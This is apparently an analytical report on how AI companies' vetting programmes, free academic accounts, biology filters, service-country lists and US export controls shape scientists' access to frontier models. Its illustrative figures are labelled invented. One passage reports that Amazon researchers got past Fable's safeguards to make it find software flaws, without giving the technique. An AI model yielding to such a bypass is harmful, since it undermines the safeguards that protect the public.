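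Molecular design may offer a larger benefit. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs, and sent the designs to outside laboratories for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. A lab that wanted five working proteins would need to test about 10 designs at the higher rate and 33 to 50 at the typical one. Running fewer tests would save money, which would matter most to labs with small budgets.

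Opus 5.5 is evidently good at protein design. In November Anthropic ran it without safeguards on a protein-design test, and it scored 82.6%, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. But the version on general sale has its own filters, so scientists whose questions Fable passes to Opus may face those filters as well as a weaker model.

Scientists without access to Mythos can still get some of its benefits. Mythos 5.1 rewrote the code of seven open-source biology models to run up to 2.5 times faster, which cut the estimated computing cost of some large analyses by 30–60%. Anthropic notes that academic labs often cannot afford such engineering, and it planned to publish the improved code. Anyone who already runs those models could then use the faster versions without asking for approval.

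### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic vets biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. At the June launch, the company expected to enrol "a small number of researchers" from various organisations. It was working with the US government on the scheme, and by late August it had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs reported that entry was by invitation only in early September. Mythos 5.1 was then open only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic wanted to add foreign partners as soon as possible.

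By the release of version 5.2 in November, life scientists could apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. The programme now also gives members Opus and Sonnet (another Anthropic model line) with looser biology filters. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a fifth less than Mythos 5.

In September, Anthropic said Mythos was open to vetted individuals as well as organisations. This could help a good scientist at a weak institution, who might pass a personal check more easily than her employer would pass a check of its security policies. On its November product page, Anthropic invites life sciences researchers to apply but describes the users as vetted organisations, so it is unclear whether she could get access without her employer.

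By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and the model's responses for 30 days to check for misuse. It is introducing an alternative that stores this data on the customer's own cloud systems. A hospital with strict rules on patient records might prefer that, but it would need cloud systems and someone to run them.

Separately from the programme, Anthropic offers a discounted plan for labs at academic and non-profit institutions, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in free credits per project. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic's August announcement of these offers, biologists and chemists could still use only Opus models. The free credits give no access to non-public models, so a poorly funded virologist could receive $50,000 in credits and be unable to spend any of it on Mythos.

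### Invitations and connections

An open application, such as the one described in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, lets scientists apply even if the company has never heard of them. A company can only invite people it has heard of, and it hears of them through earlier contracts, conferences, investors and former colleagues. Scientists at rich institutions have more of these connections.

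In the invented example from the first section, 50% of the better-resourced scientists and 30% of the less-resourced ones applied, which contributed to an elevenfold difference in access. If the company invited people instead, and had heard of 50% of the first group but only 5% of the second, access for the less-resourced group would fall from 3.4% to 0.56%, and the difference would become 64-fold.

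Yet the relative gap in output rises only from 11.6 to 11.8. Few of the less-resourced scientists could get in before, so shutting out most of the rest hardly changes the total. Anthropic has replaced invitations with applications, which is fairer to the individuals who now get through but won't narrow the gap much unless their institutions can also pass the checks.

A company can reasonably argue for starting with labs it already knows, because months of working with a lab teach it things that an application form would not. The September cases make that knowledge more valuable, since credentials had not been enough to rule out worrying research. A company can also use invitations to find people who would never have applied, perhaps by asking a foundation that funds tropical medicine to nominate labs.

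The claim is hard to test on the programme's participants because Anthropic's September announcement and November product page do not name any of the life scientists. All the participants were in the United States in September, but Anthropic was agreeing on the expansion of access with the US government, so that limit may have had nothing to do with whom the company knew. Anthropic was evidently able to work with foreign organisations, since it had already extended Project Glasswing, which gives computer security defenders access to Mythos models, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

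*Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) names six research partners: BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group. This is the closest thing to a list of Anthropic's contacts in biology. Most are drug or biotechnology companies, and The Column Group invests in such companies. None is a university or public-health agency. Anthropic does not say that the six belong to the verification programme, but if it chose its first invitees from similar contacts, academic labs in poor countries had little chance of being invited.

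Anthropic does have wider contacts. A day later, its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) presented 20 foundations, institutions and research groups "from around the world" as partners in the free-credit scheme. Anthropic could have used them to find candidates for Mythos in other countries, but whether it did is unknown. The suspicion that invitations favoured the well connected is therefore reasonable but unproven.

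### Which countries' research the filters affect

A filter that applies equally to all users can still affect some countries more than others, because countries research different subjects. Infectious disease is a large part of research in many poorer countries, and it is closely related to virology. But Anthropic also blocks drug design and molecular design, which are specialities of rich countries and their drug companies. Before any exemptions, it is not obvious which group of countries loses more.

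Testing the claim about poorer countries would require comparing fallback rates for biologists in, say, Nigeria and Germany. Anthropic has published only averages over all its users, so the claim is plausible but untested. Counting each country's papers on infectious disease would not settle the question, because the category is too broad. It includes trials of bed nets against malaria and surveys of tuberculosis patients, which involve little that the filter is meant to catch, as well as studies of how viruses enter human cells, which involve a lot.

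Some more invented numbers illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose that everyone has Fable, that it raises output by 50% on permitted topics, and that Opus raises output by 30% on blocked ones. Suppose also that the filter covers 10% of the better-resourced group's research and 30% of the other group's.

| Who is exempt from the filter | Relative gap |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.3 |
| The better-resourced group | 10.4 |
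| The less-resourced group | 9.9 |
| Everybody | 10 |

Even when exposure differs threefold, the filter changes the gap by only a few percent. The effect is larger within a blocked field. If well-funded virologists get an exemption and the others do not, the gap among virologists grows from 10 to 11.5. A country that does much of its research on viruses would be affected more than the overall figure suggests.

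Toxicology is another such field, and one of Anthropic's examples shows who might lose from a block on it. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic parts of snake venom, to explain why it is hard to separate good biology from bad. The venom research began in Brazil, and the American company Squibb turned it into a drug. Squibb is now part of Bristol Myers Squibb, one of Anthropic's six partners. Under the rules of September 2026, Anthropic could have invited the drug company to use Mythos, while a Brazilian venom laboratory would have had to use Opus.

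## Free ChatGPT accounts for academic researchers

OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers aims to provide free accounts for up to 200,000 scientists. AI companies accused of favouring rich institutions can cite such programmes in their defence, but free accounts offset a restriction only if they reach the scientists it shuts out and give them something close to what they lost.

The accounts come with OpenAI's general models, not GPT-Rosalind, and they do not lift the limits on dual-use biology. A virologist whose questions hit those limits on a paid account will hit them on a free one too, so the scheme doesn't help with her main problem. But it could help a plant biologist a great deal. GPT-Rosalind's largest lead over OpenAI's general model was only 13%, so a plant biologist who had no paid account before may gain far more from the general model than she loses by not having GPT-Rosalind.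 The package OpenAI announced in July also included more than 75 add-on skills for life scientists, in areas such as genomics and protein modelling.

### From 10,000 places to 200,000

OpenAI launched the scheme on 29 July 2026. It planned to offer 100,000 places through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Scientists at two of the world's most prestigious research institutions, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris, already had access. Other applicants had to work at a recognised, degree-granting college or university with "a high level of research activity". Each could invite four collaborators from the same institution, who counted towards the total, so the first 10,000 places might cover only 2,000 research groups.

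By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats. It put later applicants on a waitlist and held a lottery for the first 10,000 seats. If every applicant was eligible and wanted the maximum of five seats, about 15% of them won seats in the lottery.

In November, OpenAI doubled the overall target and changed most of the rules. Its help page for applicants, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, lists the new rules.

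| | July pilot | November round |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 10,000 at first | Up to 150,000 |
| Who can apply | Researchers at universities with a high level of research activity | Faculty and postdocs at eligible academic institutions in supported countries, with a recent publication |
| Collaborators | Up to four, from the same institution | Up to two, from any academic institution |
| Type of account | Pro | Plus |
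| How OpenAI allocates places | Lottery | First come, first served |

Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the pilot accounts were roughly equal to the Pro subscription, which costs $200 a month. Plus cost $20 a month in 2025, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Offers ChatGPT Plus Free for These College Students*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that OpenAI found most pilot participants would have stayed within the limits of Plus. At those prices, a year of Pro for 10,000 people is worth $24 million, and a year of Plus for 150,000 people is worth $36 million. OpenAI could therefore reach fifteen times as many scientists for 50% more money. This would be worse for a few heavy users but clearly better for scientists who had nothing before.

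### What the rules do to less-resourced applicants

The July rule excluded the chemist at the teaching college in Ohio because of her employer, however good her research was. Under the November rules, eligibility depends mostly on the applicant herself. She must have published at least one paper in an eligible field in the past three years. Her college must still be an "eligible academic institution", which the help page doesn't define, so OpenAI may still be applying the July test to it.

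A lecturer in a low-income country also has a better chance than in July, if OpenAI supports her country. But the publication rule is harder for her to meet than for a professor in Boston. She may teach most of the week and have little money for experiments, and a tool that speeds up reading and writing might be what she needs to finish a paper. OpenAI has to keep out people who only want a free account, and a publication is easy to check. Accepting publications from a longer period, say five years, would keep those people out nearly as well and exclude fewer researchers who publish slowly.

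The eligible fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics. Medicine, public health and agriculture are not included. An epidemiologist could perhaps apply as a biologist, but someone who studies why clinics run out of drugs probably could not. The public-health laboratory that struggled with GPT-Rosalind's paperwork cannot get these accounts either, because it belongs to a ministry and not a university. Hospital researchers may qualify but find the accounts of limited use. The University of Oklahoma's staff guide to the pilot, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, advises against putting protected health information in the workspace, which does not comply with the US law on patient privacy.

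In July, professors could share the grant only with colleagues at their own university. Under the new rule, a professor in Boston can give one of her two spare seats to a collaborator at a university in Kampala, though researchers can get a seat this way only if they know a professor who has the grant. By contrast, OpenAI forbids GPT-Rosalind users to give outsiders access.

The size of the scheme matters as much as its rules. UNESCO's figures imply that the world has about 12 million researchers, roughly 105,000 of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. OpenAI's November round could have covered all of the region's researchers, with 45,000 places left over. If OpenAI instead allocated places in proportion to each region's number of researchers, Sub-Saharan Africa would get about 1,300. That division would be even-handed but would leave the relative gap unchanged.

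It is unclear how OpenAI has divided the places among countries. By mid-November, 20,000 researchers had joined from 33 countries, about a sixth of the UN's members. Nearly all of them could be in the United States and Europe, or they could be spread fairly evenly. OpenAI has published a world map of waitlist sign-ups by country, but sign-ups reflect only who has heard of the scheme and wants to join. Comparing them with the accounts awarded in each country would show whether the rules favour some countries.

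### A lottery or a queue

OpenAI dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers. They probably disliked it because people planning a project want to know soon whether they will have the tool. A queue gives quick answers and is simple to run.

A queue also rewards people who hear the news first. At a large university, the research office may forward the announcement the same morning. A lecturer elsewhere may learn of it weeks later from a friend, and her internet connection may fail on the day she applies. Suppose 1,000 better-resourced and 200 less-resourced scientists, all eligible, apply within a month for 600 places. A lottery at the end of the month would give places to about half of each group, 500 and 100. If the places went in order of application and ran out after a week, when 560 of the first group and 40 of the second had applied, the success rates would be 56% and 20%. (These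 numbers are invented.)

OpenAI's actual lottery was less fair than the hypothetical one because it drew only from people who had applied in the first wave, which lasted 12 days, so hearing about the program early helped there too. It helped again in November, when OpenAI promised to email eligible people on the waitlist before opening applications to everyone else.

The order of applications matters only if the grants run out. OpenAI offered 50,000 in November, nearly four times the number of first-wave applications. If applications arrived at the summer's pace, the grants would last more than six weeks, and a lecturer who heard a month late would still get one. If they arrived five times as fast, the grants would run out in nine days, and a lottery among everyone who applied in the first month would be fairer. OpenAI could also reserve some grants for low-income countries, which would narrow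 the relative gap more than first-come, first-served or a lottery alone.

### What participants did with their accounts

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists in the scheme. Two of the three authors work at OpenAI, and the third is a paid contractor there. They used software to sort about 580,000 scientific messages, sent between 20 August and 22 September, by type of work.

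Reading and learning accounted for 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication for 27%. About two thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to find or develop research ideas. They followed up on roughly a third of requests to ask for clarification, checking or changes. Only 0.4% of requests were for the AI to carry out research by itself from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

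Little of this work needs expensive equipment, which is encouraging for poor laboratories. Writing help might also be more useful to scientists who have to publish in a foreign language.

In the most quoted result, 251 survey participants estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the estimates ranged from 2.83 times as long for writing code to 1.35 times for administration. In the same survey, 45% complained about the time they spent checking and correcting AI's answers.

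There are several reasons to doubt that excluded scientists would also work 1.9 times as fast with access, though the harm of exclusion would be very large if they did. The participants guessed this number themselves. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese report on *Nature*'s coverage, says that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville said people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. The participants had applied for more AI access and then agreed to answer questions about it, so enthusiasts were probably common among them. They also came from a pilot meant for research-intensive universities, so their answers are very weak evidence about teaching colleges.

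The survey question also compared AI with no AI. A scientist who misses out on a grant can still use the free version of ChatGPT, use another company's model, or pay for Plus. She loses only the difference between the granted account and these alternatives, which must be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI.

Even if the 1.9 figure is accurate, it would not mean 1.9 times as much research, because AI speeds up only some of the work. If the affected tasks take half of a scientist's research time, a 1.9-fold speed-up on them lets her get about 31% more done. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly 7 hours a week. That would fit a 1.9-fold speed-up on tasks that used to take about 15 hours a week. For someone who works 40 hours a week, saving 7 hours would mean getting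 roughly 21% more done. This estimate also relies on self-reports, but it is more believable.

It is hard to say whether less-resourced scientists would gain more or less than that. The largest reported speed-up is in writing code, and groups that cannot afford a programmer may benefit most from it. But Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Even in OpenAI's survey, 52% of respondents said limited time or staff held back their work, and 44% named limited funding. A poorer laboratory would reach those limits sooner. Channing and Ghosh (2025) argue in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that the main barriers to using AI in science are social and institutional, though they also count unequal access to computing power as significant. If they are right, the training OpenAI offers participants may matter about as much as the accounts.

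OpenAI could find out much more. Its August lottery split eligible applicants into winners and losers at random, as in a drug trial, so someone could compare the two groups' papers after a year or two. A queue would not allow the same comparison, because the people at the front differ from those at the back. Some losers will have bought their own accounts or won places later, but as long as many still have no account, the comparison would show what a free one adds for people who applied. OpenAI's terms allow it to combine participants' and applicants' data with public data for research on how people use ChatGPT.

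### When price excludes more people than vetting

In supported countries, ChatGPT Plus requires a paid subscription but no security review. The next table shows its price as a share of three invented monthly salaries. The salaries are round numbers, the first plausible for a scientist in a rich country and the other two for scientists in poorer countries.

| Monthly salary | Plus, $20 a month | Pro, $200 a month |
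|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.4% | 4% |
| $500 | 4% | 40% |
| $200 | 10% | 100% |

A free account changes more for a scientist who earns $200 than for one who earns $5,000. The scientist on $200 would have to pay for Plus with money she could otherwise spend on food and rent. The one on $5,000 will hardly notice the cost, and her university may pay for it anyway, so a free account may only save money that she or her university was already spending.

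Vetting affects only scientists who work on blocked topics. If 10 of the 100 scientists at a poor university do, vetting would shut out about nine of them, because in the invented example from the first section only 14% of less-resourced applicants would pass both the check on their institution and the final approval. Price would exclude more people than vetting if at least ten of the 100 could not afford a subscription, which seems very likely at these salaries. In an institute where all 100 are virologists, vetting would shut out 86, and price would exclude as many only if almost none of them could afford a subscription.

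A free or cheap general account probably matters more to most poor scientists than a fairer vetting scheme, but fairer vetting probably matters more to virologists. OpenAI also sells a cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, which it has offered free for a year in India. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Go is now free in India* notes that most countries where Go was on sale were poorer ones, although Norway and Spain had it too. Go gives less access to advanced features than Plus, but unlike the academic scheme it doesn't require a publication or a university post.

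The academic grants last for up to 12 months. After that, the lecturer on $200 a month will have to pay for a subscription, win another grant or go back to the free version. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) points to a commercial motive, since the scheme may help OpenAI sell to universities. A company looking for future customers has less reason to seek out universities that will never be able to pay.

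### Schemes that choose by project or by need

Anthropic gives free credits to projects it considers high-impact. That programme, which started in May 2025, and Anthropic's discounted plan for labs have together supported hundreds of projects, including some in medicine, which is not on OpenAI's list of fields. Anthropic's grants are worth up to $50,000 each, compared with $720 for an OpenAI grant from the November round, which provides three Plus seats for a year. Anthropic's approach suits groups that already have an ambitious project and can describe it well, while OpenAI's is open to many more people and suits those who want help with everyday work.

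OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes an older and much smaller scheme, which offers universities and non-profits up to $1,000 of API credit. The research has to be about the responsible use of AI, its risks or its effects on society, so a chemist would not qualify. However, the grants directory Granted AI says the scheme prioritises early-career researchers in supported countries, especially those with limited financial or institutional resources. If OpenAI applied the same priority to its 200,000 academic places, the chemist in Ohio and the lecturer on $200 a month would be among the first to be considered.

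## Country restrictions, from service lists to export controls

A scientist can use an AI company's models, free or paid, only if the company offers its service where she lives. As of about May 2026, OpenAI's list of supported countries for its API leaves out Hong Kong and eight UN members: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Every African country is on the list, including Somalia, Eritrea and South Sudan.

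So the list does not exclude the poorest countries as a group. The roughly 105,000 researchers in Sub-Saharan Africa all live in supported countries. If China matched the average rate for Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, it would have about 3 million researchers, a quarter of the world's total. China is also strong in science, since *The Geography of Science* finds that it now produces more than 35% of publications in top journals.

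If Cuba, Syria and Venezuela had researchers at the average rates for their regions, they would together have about 55,000. War and economic collapse have probably made the real number a good deal smaller. China has many more scientists, but those in these three countries have far fewer alternatives.

### Sanctions, local law and company policy

OpenAI does not explain why each country is absent, so the reasons are partly guesswork. US sanctions are enough to explain the absence of Cuba, Iran and North Korea, where American companies can do very little business. Sanctions on Belarus, Russia and Venezuela have been narrower, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions on Syria in 2025. OpenAI may have had some choice about those four countries, though legal caution might also explain why it stayed out of them.

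ChatGPT is unavailable in China for at least two reasons. OpenAI doesn't offer its service there, and the Chinese government has long blocked ChatGPT, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* points out. Even if OpenAI added China to its list of supported countries, a chemist in Wuhan might still be unable to open the website. Hong Kong's exclusion is more clearly due to company policy, because the mainland's internet filters do not apply there.

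Some countries have lacked access only temporarily. Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Cameroon and Vietnam did not have ChatGPT when it came out in November 2022, but all had access within a year. Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023 in a dispute over data privacy. Canada, a wealthy US ally, had to wait when Anthropic opened Claude.ai to users in 95 countries, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada*. A country may be missing from a service list just because the company has not added it yet.

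The lists also affect visitors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that travellers may have trouble logging in, and that an account used from an unsupported country can be suspended. A Kenyan biologist visiting a partner laboratory in Beijing for a month may have to work without OpenAI's services. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* requires users of Claude.ai to be physically in a supported place and to have a phone number from one. Because these rules are about location, an Iranian doctoral student in Berlin can satisfy them as easily as her German colleagues can.

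Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) bars organisations controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A seed company in Basel with a Chinese parent would lose access even if all its scientists were Swiss.

Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their staff object. It also fears that the companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models. Neither concern has much to do with seeds, but Anthropic cannot easily tell from a company's questions where the answers will end up. The rule targets corporate ownership, so it should rarely affect a university.

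### Poor countries and rival countries

Four invented laboratories show how differently these rules work from the ones in earlier sections.

| Laboratory | Supported country? | Would it pass vetting? | Can it afford a subscription? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded, Shanghai | No | Cannot apply | Yes |
| Poor, Kampala | Yes | Probably not | With difficulty |
| Poor, Havana | No | Cannot apply | With difficulty |
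| Well-funded, Zurich | Yes | Probably | Yes |

A subsidy would help scientists in Kampala but not those in Shanghai, who would benefit from adding China to the service list, if Beijing allowed it. Scientists in Havana need both a subsidy and a place on the list. The exclusion of Chinese scientists is also partly intentional, while that of Ugandan scientists is not. The US National Institutes of Health likewise excluded scientists by country on purpose in 2025, when it barred those in six of the eight countries missing from the list from some of its data.

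Excluding a rival country can even narrow the relative gap between better-resourced and less-resourced scientists. Suppose, as in the first section, that the better-resourced group produces 100 units of research and the less-resourced group 10, and that a model raises its users' output by half. Everyone in a supported country uses the model, but a quarter of the better-resourced group, and none of the less-resourced group, live in an excluded country. The outputs become 137.5 and 15, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to 9.2.

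That is a poor kind of equality, since it comes entirely from holding back good laboratories. The complaint that restrictions favour some nations is stronger here. If two equally well-funded laboratories, one in Zurich and one in Shanghai, started with the same output, and access to the restricted AI raised Zurich's by 50%, Zurich would produce 50% more than Shanghai. If Shanghai had a substitute that raised its output by 30%, the difference would be about 15%. Chinese laboratories do have such substitutes, including good open-weight models from Chinese companies.

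### ChatGPT use where OpenAI did not offer it

Scientists in countries left off the list still used ChatGPT in 2023. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of its use in about 340,000 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints came from arXiv, which is strongest in computing, physics and mathematics, and from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine.

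Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". To exploit this, the researchers took abstracts from before its release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. The classifier uses four standard statistical methods to estimate the probability that ChatGPT helped write an abstract, and counts the abstract as assisted if the average of the four estimates is above 50%.

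The classifier was right on 97% of biology and medicine abstracts and 94% of arXiv abstracts that it had not seen in training. It also identified nearly 99% of 70 published papers whose authors had declared that they used AI, compared with 24% for GPTZero, a commercial detector.

If the classifier mistook non-native speakers' English for AI-generated text, the comparison between countries would be unreliable, so the researchers also checked for this. In preprints from before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged 2.4% of biology and medicine abstracts from restricted countries and 2.0% of those from other countries. On arXiv, the error rate was lower for restricted countries, at 2.8% compared with 4.5%.

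Bao and colleagues estimate that scientists had used ChatGPT in 12.6% of preprints by August 2023. The share was about 22% for China and 11% for countries where ChatGPT was legally available. After adjusting for subject and month, use was about 8 percentage points higher in restricted countries than in the others for biology and medicine, and 2 points higher on arXiv. Neither difference was significant in the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot.

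Blocks may reduce use even in countries where use is high. Scientists who write in a foreign language have more use for an editor, and this could hide a block's effect. If scientists would have used ChatGPT for 40% of Chinese preprints without the block and used it for 22% with it, the block would have cut use by nearly half, yet China's rate would still be higher than Britain's. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found traces of AI about four times as often in papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan as in papers from the UK or Australia. Because OpenAI offers its services in South Korea and Taiwan, this pattern supports the idea that scientists use AI more when they write in a foreign language.

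To address this objection, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still about 2 points higher in the restricted ones. This helps, but the countries also differ in other ways. For example, if Chinese scientists were under more pressure to publish than Japanese ones, they would also have wanted ChatGPT more.

Nearly all the preprints from restricted countries came from China, Russia and Iran, and over 80% from China alone, so the study provides almost no evidence about Cuba or Syria. It also measures only the polishing of abstracts, and a scientist who can occasionally get a paragraph corrected may not be able to use the model every day or build it into her laboratory's software.

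In mid-2024, a few months after the study's last preprints in March, OpenAI began to block API traffic from places not on its list, and developers in China lost access, according to ChinaTalk's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that scientists used AI in 82% of Chinese and 78% of Iranian biomedical papers in 2025. By then they had many models to choose from, some of them Chinese, so the estimates show that scientists in restricted countries were using AI but not whether it came from OpenAI.

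The identity checks for research models are even stricter. An applicant for GPT-Rosalind has to show a government ID, and her institution has to pass a review, which is far more than opening a chatbot account required in 2023. The older evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether country limits on research models will work.

### Which scientists gain most from language models

If scientists abroad use AI largely to write English, they should also lose the most without it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) seemed to quantify this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They ran an AI-text detector over the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints and counted each scientist as an adopter from their first flagged abstract. They then compared how adopters' preprint output changed after adoption with the change among similar scientists who had not adopted AI.

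| Collection | All adopters | Asian names, Asian institutions | Caucasian names, English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 43.0% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | Not above 46.2% |
| SSRN (social science and law) | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

If these gains are taken at face value, a biologist in Asia without a language model would lose nearly half of the papers she could have published with one. Kusumegi and colleagues expected countries where English is not the native language to gain a larger share of scientific output.

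Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in a critique with the same main title, showed that the method produces such gains even when AI has no effect, because it dates adoption by the first flagged preprint. Suppose that for years a scientist posts either two preprints or none each month, with equal chance, so she averages one a month. A detector flags 30% of her preprints at random. No preprints were flagged in the months before the first flag, so months without preprints are overrepresented among those months. She averages 0.66 preprints a month before the first flag and 1 afterwards, so she appears to have become 52% more productive, though her underlying rate never changed.

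Renault and colleagues demonstrated the problem on real data. They replaced the AI detector with rules that could not detect AI, such as flagging abstracts that contained the word "theory" or "from". They also moved the analysis to a period that ended in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Every version produced a rise in output, some smaller and some larger than the original estimate.

The comparison between regions is probably distorted too. The spurious gain grows with the share of preprints that the detector flags. In the example, the gain would be 12% rather than 52% if the detector flagged 10% of them. Scientists in Asia use AI more in their writing, so they would appear to gain more even if nobody gained anything. This effect may explain some or all of the difference between regions.

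As Renault and colleagues say, none of this proves that language models are useless to scientists. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) reports a similar regional pattern, with a gain in 2025 of about 97% for researchers in countries whose languages are distant from English and 57% in English-speaking countries. Those figures need the same placebo tests before anyone relies on them.

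Studying people who lost a tool through no choice of their own is a better way to measure the effect of exclusion. Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, studied Google's departure from China and found that economists there published about 28% less than economists elsewhere in the region. For language models, the previous section's estimate of roughly 21% more work done is weak because it relies on scientists' own reports of hours saved, but it is still more believable than 89%. Bao and colleagues give some reason to expect a modest number. They found that preprints with traces of ChatGPT got slightly more readers, but no significant increase in citations, and did not appear in better journals.

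### The AI Diffusion Rule

Governments can impose much stricter limits than a company's service list. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none of the chips. All other countries were capped at about 50,000 chips each over several years unless a government or company made special arrangements.

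The groups reflected how much the US trusted each country and had little to do with wealth. The middle group included India, Poland and Switzerland along with most of Africa. Some very poor countries, such as Somalia and Sudan, were in the last group because of the embargoes.

The cap's direct effect on African science would have been tiny. For countries in the middle group, orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips did not count toward the cap. At $30,000 a chip, that is $51 million of hardware, more than almost any university in a poor country could afford. The cap would have affected companies planning large data centres, and perhaps indirectly scientists who hoped to rent computing power from one nearby.

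The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not those of open-weight models. Developers of closed models keep the weights private anyway, so a scientist in Nairobi using such a model over the internet would have noticed no change. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), also describes the rule as controlling weights and not models. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, so the rule left no data on how such country groups affect research.

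### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The next control did affect scientists who only wanted to ask a model questions. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, that evening.

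An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic retrained its filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

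Foreign scientists noticed the loss of access immediately. French research minister Philippe Baptiste said colleagues in mathematics had warned him they could no longer use leading US models, according to Science|Business' *Labs should avoid becoming too dependent on the US*. British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had turned off the model while researchers were studying it and hospitals were piloting it, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

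The research lost in those weeks was probably small. Fable had been out for three days, so few people can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Nineteen days are about 5% of a year, so even if Fable had made a mathematician 50% more productive than the next best model did, she would have lost only 2.6% of a year's work. Biologists lost almost nothing, because Anthropic was sending nearly all their questions to a weaker model at the time.

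Mythos, the stronger model, is a more serious case because the preference for US organisations lasted months. Just before the order, Anthropic's pool of trusted partners had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Foreign partners, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised only to keep working with the government to expand their access. As late as September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to US organisations.

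The order could also have divided laboratories inside the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were born or educated abroad. Many of them will be citizens by now and so exempt from a nationality rule, but the order could still have left an Indian postdoc unable to use a model that her American colleague could use. The government's letter of 26 June exempted only the foreign employees of certain trusted partners, so it helped only those at well-connected institutions.

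While the models were still off, Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI centre at the Swiss university EPFL, told Science|Business that foreigners should get access back in the longer term, because a permanent restriction would be financially ruinous for US AI companies. But he thought those companies might end up checking their users as banks do. He called the result "a sort of class division of researchers", in which most European scientists would pass the checks, but one with a Chinese postgraduate in the lab, or a research topic the US government disliked, might not.

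Europeans disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build its own capable models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with Mythos or Fable. He would secure access through contracts backed by data-centre investments and credible trade threats. Mattias Björnmalm, who leads an association of European universities, thinks abandoning US models would be an overreaction.

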